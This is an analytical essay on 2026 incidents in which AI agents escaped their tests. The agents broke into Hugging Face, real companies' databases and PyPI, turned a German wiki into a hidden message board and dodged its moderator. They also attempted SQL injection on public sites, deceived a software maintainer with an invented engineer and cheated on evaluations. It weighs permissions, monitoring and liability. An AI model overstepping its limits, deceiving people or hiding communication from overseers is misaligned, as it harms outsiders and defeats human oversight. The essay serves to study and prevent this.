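The distinctions matter more to those responsible for preventing another attack. If the problem is incomplete instructions, better instructions should help, and the later replication suggests that they do. If an agent will also ignore instructions it has understood, its operator needs limits that don't depend on the agent's compliance.

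### The meaning the shift argument needs

The shift argument depends only on agents doing things that the people who set their tasks did not ask for and would not have approved, not on agents having their own goals. The risk may even be more widespread if such goals aren't required, because every working agent has an assigned goal that it could pursue by unacceptable means. Evidence that models form and pursue their own goals would support a different and more alarming argument about humans losing control of AI.

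The July incident is strong evidence for the claim that the shift argument depends on, but it comes from a narrow setting. AISI had already asked its agents to attack something, so they departed from their task mainly in whom they attacked. An agent that answers customers' emails would have to depart much further from its task to do anything similar. The gym case suggests that agents can also overstep on harmless errands, though it is much weaker evidence.

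The argument does not depend on evidence that agents break stated limits, but the risk would be harder to manage if they do. If agents always obeyed such limits, Desai's remedy of specifying them would do much to reduce the risk. *AI Safety* reports that before the Hugging Face attack, an agent noted that exploiting external infrastructure was "outside intended scope" and then used its peers' actions to justify its own. That agent had understood the limit, so restating it might have done little good. CSIRO also notes that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find, and that even a clear rule works only if the agent recognises when it applies.

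## Whether the incidents show that the risk has shifted

During 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models repeatedly did things that nobody had asked for or would have approved. Within days, The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?* grouped AISI's incident with the two companies' own disclosures. In September the list grew to include a German wiki and several public websites. The shift argument's third premise, that this keeps happening, depends on reading these cases as a trend. But the agents were working on quite different tasks, and all the cases became public within ten weeks, some of them months after they happened.

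### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion adds dates and causes to what the security executives told Tredger. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review that it uses for customers' agents, and relied on a closed test environment to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

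The agents reached the internet on 8 July and inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

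The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. It did not find evidence until 20 July that the attackers might be its own agents.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the package service, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

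### Anthropic's three companies

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest cases dated from April.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments supplied by the security company Irregular. The models had undergone safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds, and their prompts included the false statement that they had no internet access.

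In four runs, Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with a matching domain name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact. An internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application before it identified the company as real and stopped.

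The remaining run was Mythos 5's attack through PyPI. The model needed an email address to register an account there, and it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to get money to pay for a phone number, but eventually found an email provider that would accept it. The malicious package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it.

Anthropic had reached two organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these incidents might never have become public.

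### The German wiki

Outside researchers found the next case while searching the internet for unauthorised agent behaviour in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, told Reuters that they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit.

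Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A human moderator noticed the spam and cleaned it up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The last edits came on 1 and 2 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used the site for roughly two months, but Willison's dates cover less than six weeks.

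The agents were trading answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One of the backup pages was about construction wages, so at least some questions seem to have involved looking up facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that the agents shared both answers and ways around the restrictions they worked under.

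OpenAI disputed that this was hacking. It has a point, since the site accepts edits from anyone, and the known harm was mostly clutter and a moderator's wasted time. But the agents used a stranger's website to get round their restrictions, and they worked to defeat the person cleaning it up.

OpenAI also told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in its report on that incident. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* reports, citing Reuters' sources, that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without making it public.

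### Government and university websites

In May and June, agents running on OpenAI's models tried to break into public websites while collecting data. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May When Prompted* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of at least four such incidents. Transluce, an AI oversight research lab, identified three of them, and OpenAI confirmed them all.

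The three targets were an Australian government public health website, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a site for public statistics. When the agents had trouble getting the data, they tried standard hacking techniques, including SQL injection, which puts database commands into an ordinary request to try to make the site run them. Transluce found only a few such attempts in each case and no evidence that any worked. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken three months to tell his government.

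Transluce traced related activity back to 6 March, when an agent was trying to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Each method it tried was a little further from what a person would consider looking something up. It began with a direct request and moved on to an outside tool for turning web pages into text. Its last method was to write a small program into a web address and get a URL-scanning service to open that address.

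The researchers also released a dataset of tens of thousands of queries that agents had apparently sent through the scanning service. An agent stuck on one question can send many queries, so this figure is not a count of incidents under investigation.

### Hacking tests and ordinary tasks

| Incident | When the agents acted | Task | Who found it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three companies | From April | Hacking test | Anthropic | 30 July |
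| Government and university websites | May and June | Collecting data | Transluce, for three of at least four | 23 September |
| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | Timed test, apparently of looking things up | Outside researchers | Early September |
| Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | Hacking test | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | Hacking test | AISI | 4 August |

The three hacking tests caused the most serious intrusions, but they are also the easiest to discount because their operators had told the agents to attack something and had switched off safeguards. A company whose agents process invoices could reasonably think that the tests' results don't apply to it.

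The incidents involving the wiki and the public websites are harder to dismiss as evidence that the risk has shifted. Nobody had told those agents to attack anything, but they turned to hacking techniques or someone else's website when the permitted route failed. Transluce concluded that agents can act maliciously as a means of completing a mundane task.

OpenAI's technical report supports this with examples from training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so it tried to hack the package service to get online. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. A third had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the site didn't allow. It discovered that its browser had full control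 of the machine and used that to change the time.

In many of these cases, the agent had a task that it could not finish by permitted means. AISI's faulty prompt accidentally created this situation, as did the unreachable targets in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's figures show how strongly such tasks can affect what agents do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Missing files and broken links are common in office work too, so this finding is more relevant to ordinary companies than any finding about hacking.

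Still, the agents seem to have been doing these ordinary tasks in training or tests rather than in everyday use. OpenAI's May examples come from training runs, and the wiki agents were taking a test. The website attempts probably also came from training or testing, because the traffic Transluce studied went to many of the same data sources as the wiki agents' traffic and collapsed on the same day. None of these incidents is evidence about agents working for paying customers. The Australian gym booking is closer to everyday use than any of them.

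Customers' agents also run with more safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with its production software and system prompt could reduce their tendency to attack out-of-scope systems in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs that it checked.

That is a big improvement, but a large number of actions can offset it. If a hundredfold reduction took the out-of-scope rate from 1 action in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the hypothetical company with 500 agents would still have ten such actions a day. In addition, OpenAI measured the reduction on hacking tasks. A filter that blocks hacking requests would not block a request for public health statistics, so it would have to catch the agent's later commands instead.

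### What 10 runs in 122 can measure

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8.2%. This figure depends on how many runs AISI gave each model:

(43 × 20.9% + 35 × 2.9% + 44 × 0%) ÷ 122 = 8.2%

The 8.2% misbehavior rate depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models, so it isn't a general rate for AI agents. Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 35 and the other five models in 44 combined. If AISI had given all seven models the same number of runs and each had misbehaved as often as it did in these tests, the average would have been 3.4%. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been 20.9%.

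The separate rates are also imprecise. Standard 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5, 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0% to 8% for the other five models combined. These data can't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than the five models with no incidents. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because the calculation assumes the runs were fully independent, and they were not.

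Anthropic's review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's rate was about 1 in 12, roughly 1,900 times higher. Most of that gap probably has little to do with how well the models behaved. AISI gave every agent an open connection, whereas Anthropic meant to give its agents none. Anthropic's total includes every run in which an agent might have found a way out. Anthropic was also looking for break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted lesser acts such as signing up for outside services.

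Neither AISI's number nor Anthropic's is an estimate for an agent at work in a company, though commentators can quote AISI's to alarm readers and Anthropic's to reassure them.

### Three reasons for a rise in reports

An increase in reported incidents can come from more use, worse behaviour or better detection:

reported incidents = agent runs × rate of unsanctioned behaviour × share that somebody finds and publishes

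Suppose developers run agents a million times in spring, 1 run in 100,000 goes out of bounds, and somebody publishes 1 in 10 of those cases, which produces one report. If the number of runs doubles by autumn and people publish half the cases, there will be ten reports, even though the agents go out of bounds at the same rate.

Closer searching clearly explains part of the summer's increase. Anthropic searched because of a disclosure by OpenAI and found cases from as far back as April. Von Arx and Byrd were specifically looking for the kind of activity they found. Axios reports that volunteers kept finding more sites after their report. Modern Diplomacy's *OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Used 10+ Sites for Unauthorized Communications* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that agents had used at least ten others. OpenAI also searched millions of old runs with better tools for detecting this behaviour.

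Reviewing old records is a good way to separate the three causes, because reviewers can apply one definition to earlier and later runs and compare the rates per run. AISI announced such an audit of its past evaluations in August. By the time of the first unsanctioned action, models were known to cheat inside tests but not to deceive outsiders. Four days earlier, on 21 July, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations and warned that more capable models might find unforeseen ways to cheat or try harder to hide it.

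The scanning service's records are also useful because the service kept them before anyone was looking for agents. They show a first attempt in early March, thousands of requests from mid-April, and a sudden collapse on the day the wiki activity stopped. Transluce also saw the methods become more aggressive between March and June. But the sudden collapse suggests that much of the traffic came from a few large runs at one company, so the records may reflect OpenAI's schedule more than the behaviour of agents in general. Transluce still found similar activity as late as 16 September.

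Some evidence shows behaviour itself getting worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the research model and found that the model probed its surroundings beyond permitted limits more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. Neither wider use nor closer searching can explain this, since OpenAI reviewed the whole run afterwards. OpenAI says training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

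In AISI's 100 simulated exercises, attacks became more common with each new OpenAI model but much rarer in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5. Some of that fall may come from models recognising the test.

After the wiki report, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 472* (2026) that agent escapes may be "the new normal", because more capable agents will increasingly find ways to communicate and form groups. His position gives him both inside knowledge of the subject and a stake in it. OpenAI's data on serious messages fit his prediction, but AISI's results suggest that a developer can make a model more capable without making it more likely to attack strangers.

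The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more careful after Anthropic's disclosure. It advised clients that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical, but did not establish an industry pattern. There were more cases by the end of September, but the advice still seems mostly right. All the intrusions and attempts involved models from the same two developers, which may have had more incidents than their competitors or may have looked harder and published more.

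### Whether one risk has replaced another

Even if harmful actions are becoming more common, the main risk has shifted only if information risks are now smaller than the risks from harmful actions, and nothing in these incidents suggests that they are. Stojan cites a fivefold rise in detections of longer prompt injections, which suggests the opposite.

Much of the harm was a loss of information, and in all three cases the agents acted to get information. The agents at Hugging Face took credentials, private code and private data. The most serious thing Opus 4.7 did was access several hundred rows in a database. The agents that attacked the Australian health website were trying to extract its data.

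Other acts did not depend on exposing anything. Mythos 5 tried to change other people's software on GitHub and through PyPI. On OpenAI's own network, an agent planted a malicious file under a trusted name so that a machine in its test would run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the file.

AISI called its incident, together with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape". It wrote that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority during internal research or privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models. This differs from the shift argument because AISI added a danger without saying that misuse had become less dangerous. OpenAI took a similar view of the remedies, writing that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as vital as ever.

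The incidents therefore support a weaker claim than the shift argument does. Agents have added a risk from unsanctioned actions to the existing risk of leaks, and they have also found new ways to cause leaks. Determining whether unsanctioned actions are now the larger risk would require figures on total losses from each, which a handful of incidents can't provide.

### A forecast of lost control

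*Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looks much further ahead. Because it is a forecast, it can't show that the risk has already shifted, but the 2026 incidents can still be compared with it.

The most relevant evidence is that OpenAI struggled to regain control of its own systems. Its repairs of 5 and 6 July held until 8 July, when agents found another way to pass messages and another way out. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across key material and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to become administrators again. Responders then removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

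But OpenAI regained control by stopping all training and use of the research model on 25 July and shutting down the last related version four days later. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself out of its test environment or deliberately tried to escape. The failures of control in 2026 were serious and sometimes lasted for weeks, but the developers and testers could still switch the agents off.

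## Permissions, oversight and liability

A company can start limiting what its agents can do before it knows whether leaks or unsanctioned actions are the larger risk. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its British, American, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. AISI could not have followed that advice in July, because it was testing how much damage the models could do, but it could have used most of the agencies' other controls. Some of these would have prevented the attack on myNetwork, and others would have made little difference.

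### An identity for every agent

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with cryptographic keys that no other agent shares. They also want the organisation to keep a register of approved agents, refuse access to any agent or key not on it, and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. Without these measures, logs can be misleading. In one of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name.

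Better identities for agents would have changed little in July. AISI could already tell its own agents apart, and its register would have had no effect on GitHub, where the agents opened accounts under invented names. Demir could have known he was arguing with an AI agent only if GitHub had required proof of who or what was behind each account. That requirement would also have put a considerable burden on human contributors, who fix other people's software without pay.

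OpenAI would have gained more from a register of approved accounts. Its responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its network, and routine checks against the register should have exposed them sooner.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

The agencies say that, under least privilege, an agent should get permission only for particular operations on particular resources, with credentials that expire when the job is done. For AISI's agents, that could have meant access to only a few download sites.

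AISI says it was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that AISI's prompt set out which networks were in scope, but the agents' connection reached the whole internet. When the two differed, Kelly writes, "the reachable network won." A restricted connection would also have limited GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied on outside internet services. OpenAI reports that a server in that run made attack code available on the public internet, although the set-up didn't work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

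Another advantage of an enforced limit is that it still works when the agent's reasoning is wrong. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, even if it still believed he was fictional. AISI's clerical error, which wrongly excluded the intended route, would also have mattered less, because the agents would have wasted a lot of computing time without disturbing anyone.

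Instructions are still worth writing. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules alongside hard constraints that an agent cannot override, and the two kinds of protection multiply if they fail independently. In AISI's replication, a direct order not to attack left Mythos 5 attacking in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%. If a network block failed 1 time in 100, the chance of an attack getting through both would be:

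12% × 1% = 0.12%, or about 1 in 800

The 1% is only an illustration, and the real figure could be much higher if a model can find flaws in the block. OpenAI's agents did get out of a network that was supposed to be closed.

In November, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments* applied similar advice to tests like AISI's, in which the tester reduces or disables a model's safeguards. It cautions against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. AISI had considered what its agents needed the internet for, but had not anticipated that they would use it to target people.

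### Gajjar's budget and rulebook

Khetan Gajjar, a Mimecast executive, wants to limit what AI agents can spend as well as what they can access. In *AI agents without enforced scope the next insider threat*, Gibson (2026) reports his advice that no agent should have an unlimited budget for spending or tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge. Gajjar says an agent that uses up its budget should stop, slow down or ask a person for more, as a human team running up a large bill would have to do.

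A budget limits harmful and useful actions alike, but reaching the limit gives someone a chance to check what the agent is doing. The worst July run lasted 34.5 hours, and a forced pause partway through might have led AISI to discover the attack. The pause might also have come too late, or cut short an honest attempt at a task designed to take a long time.

Gajjar also recommends a rulebook for judging each request in context, including the type of agent, whom it is acting for, which systems it is requesting and how much of its budget is left. He complains that companies have high-level principles for AI but rarely turn them into rules that their systems enforce. A rule for the July test might have let a hacking agent fetch software but not register accounts or write to anyone, though, as with any rulebook, someone would have had to think of that in advance.

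His employer, Mimecast, sells security products. He wants companies to track where data comes from, where it goes and who or what is moving it, across browsers, desktop applications, AI platforms and the connections between programs. Few companies could do that without buying something. Mimecast has less to gain from his advice to set a spending limit, which is much cheaper to follow.

### Approval before an action that nobody can undo

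The agencies recommend that a person approve any high-impact or hard-to-reverse action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This would have been essential in July, because Mythos 5 treated its attack as a legitimate move in an exercise. An AISI employee who saw a request to send malware to a stranger would surely have refused it.

Reversibility alone would have been a poor trigger for approval, though. GitHub can close an account and a maintainer can reject a proposed change, so many of the agent's early steps looked easy to undo. The agent could not take back its messages to the developers, but it had already built the attack by the time it sent them. The agencies also give network egress, or traffic leaving the organisation's network, as an example of an action that may need approval. Requiring approval for all such traffic would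 have caught the first contact with GitHub, but also every harmless download. Approval therefore works best after network rules have dealt with routine traffic.

The agencies also advise configuring agents to stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. This helps only if the agent detects the uncertainty, and Mythos 5 showed little doubt when AISI's researchers later told it to check whether the maintainer was real.

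Approvals slow work down, and a company with many agents can't have people review every action. The hypothetical company with 500 agents takes 100,000 actions a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, reviewing them all would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 full-time employees. If only 1 action in 100 needs approval, one person can handle the 1,000 requests in a little over eight hours, but agents working at night would still have to wait until morning.

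That person would also be likely to start approving requests out of habit before long, because nearly all of them should be approved. Even if all 10 of the company's daily out-of-scope actions are among the 1,000 requests, the right answer is yes 99% of the time. If habit reduces the share of bad requests the person catches from 90% to 50%, the number that get through rises from one a day to five. The company's records will then list all five as authorised by a human, which may be worse than having no approval step.

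One way to reduce the burden is to give agents more freedom gradually. The agencies recommend limited access at first, more autonomy as an agent performs reliably, and less again after a failure. But a short trial can miss rare behaviour. In July, 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved no unsanctioned action. If runs were independent, a company that relaxed its controls when the first five runs were clean would have done so for Mythos 5 about 31% of the time, or (34 ÷ 43)⁵. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when being evaluated, so even a long trial may be misleading.

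### Protection that depends on one person

The July attack needed approval from only one person, the maintainer of myNetwork, who had never agreed to take part in AISI's test. He refused, but only after Demir's warning. AISI had in effect left its last safeguard to two strangers, one of whom was looking for experience to put on a job application.

Requiring two reviewers is the usual answer to this weakness, but it works only if they judge independently. If each reviewer misses a malicious change 20% of the time, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the second simply trusts the first, both will miss it 20% of the time. The Mythos 5 agent exploited this kind of trust when it invented an engineer who claimed to have checked the code. Projects that count approvals therefore need to verify that each one comes from a different, real person, which again is difficult on a site open to anyone.

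AISI gave other organisations conventional advice to get the basics of security right and be careful when accepting code from outside. This is sensible, but it relies on potential victims to guard against attacks that the agent's operator is much better placed to prevent.

### Monitoring while an agent works

AISI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. Live monitoring of the test could have greatly shortened that delay, because registering accounts and writing to strangers are plainly visible actions.

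People could not have done this monitoring by reading every message. The agents sent 212,840 over the four days, an average of about 37 a minute. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that the logs are long and repetitive. They recommend using software that looks for unusual behaviour and can pause an agent, and comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions.

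Developers commonly use one AI agent to monitor another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which the monitor reviews the other agent's actions and the reasoning text that agent writes while planning. AISI's pre-release testing of models suggests that several of the properties this arrangement depends on are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

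A bad justification could also mislead a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, as it would have misled one of Anthropic's own monitors in the PyPI attack. In July, a monitor would have worked better if it had ignored the explanation and flagged the contact with outsiders.

Someone must then be willing to act on the alarm, and AISI handled this part well on 28 July. Gajjar argues that security teams too often invest in detection but can't intervene in real time. OpenAI also fell short in June, when its on-call team saw no need to stop a run that a tool had flagged. The Australian agency's November publication recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and making sure operators can isolate a system or end a test.

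### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing that week.

It had made the three changes it promised in August. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, whereas access was previously granted by default. It introduced live monitoring designed to flag or block out-of-scope actions. It also reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, and its August plans included checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

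Of these changes, the network controls would probably have helped most in July. Live monitoring would have been a useful backup, and checking the prompts should have revealed the clerical error behind the two worst runs. AISI's three commitments do not include separate identities or human approval, which seems reasonable for long tests in which agents work unattended and have no legitimate reason to contact outsiders.

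The pause also had a drawback, because for roughly two months AISI did not run its riskiest cyber tests while developers kept building more capable models.

### Who answers for an action nobody ordered

The agencies tell organisations to decide in advance who is legally accountable for their agents and who owns the risk. In their example, several agents jointly approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. Each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can establish which component or design choice caused the error. A written policy can at least settle who is accountable for the error inside the company, but not what the company owes to an outsider.

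Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026) that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. His example of the alarming side of AI agents is the intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI called a "warning shot" in its August report.

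The first part of his argument is easy to accept, because the law has long held people responsible for things they didn't order. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, and a business can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. An agent is not a legal person, so a claim has to be against the people and companies involved. In the Australian gym case, these would be the user, the developer of his agent and the gym. A court would not need a new theory of responsibility to divide the blame for the cancelled booking among them, though doing so might be tedious.

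Loss of control makes this harder in at least two ways. First, the victim may not know whom to blame. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems four days before even OpenAI had evidence of whose agents might be responsible. Second, negligence usually depends on what a careful operator would have foreseen, which is difficult to judge when agents surprise the people who built them.

AISI's incident falls between the two. It caused no known harm, so there was nothing to compensate. If the maintainer had accepted a working version of the malicious code and it had damaged users' computers, several parties would have shared the responsibility.

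| Party | What it controlled | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | The instructions, the internet connection and the monitoring | It did not expect agents to target people |
| Anthropic | The model's training | AISI designed the test and switched off the classifiers |
| GitHub | The accounts and the site's rules | It suspended accounts, and the agent kept opening or appealing them |
| The maintainer | The decision to accept the code | The agent deceived him |

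AISI would have been the most responsible, since it controlled the access that let the agent reach outsiders. Its surprise would have been only a partial defence, because four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI itself had warned about cheating and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. But Anthropic could hardly have blamed the test alone, since most other models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's later simulations.

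Each published incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. An operator who now gives an unmonitored agent open internet access, with no limits on whom it contacts, would struggle to persuade a court that the result was unforeseeable. Ordinary negligence law may therefore come to cover many cases that looked new in July.

Liability is still hard to assign when the operator takes every sensible precaution and the agent causes harm anyway. Either the victim bears the loss or the law makes the operator pay without proof of fault, as many legal systems already do for unusually dangerous activities. Making the operator pay seems fairer to me because the operator, unlike the victim, chose to run the agent. But it could discourage the kind of testing that brought Mythos 5's behaviour to light.

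### The European investigations

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information from both companies and was assessing their replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

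Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the requests public in October. They concern the intrusions into Hugging Face and the three companies that Anthropic's models attacked, not AISI's test. Both developers had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used among the subjects of the AI Office's first requests. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

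The main legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The lawyers' reading has a practical drawback, since the most serious intrusions of 2026 all took place in tests. An exemption that covered them would leave the AI Office with little authority over a danger until the developer released the model. But a very narrow exemption could expose developers to penalties for running the tests that reveal what their models might do. It would make sense to distinguish experiments that stay inside the laboratory from those that reach other people's computers, but the Commission and the courts will have to settle whether the Act's wording allows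 that. Either way, a fine would go to the authorities and not to the organisations the agents broke into.

Britain is relying on cooperation for now. In September the prime minister committed the government to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, including risks that arise during development. AISI plans to develop better practices with the industry and is not seeking to make them compulsory, though they could later inform formal standards.
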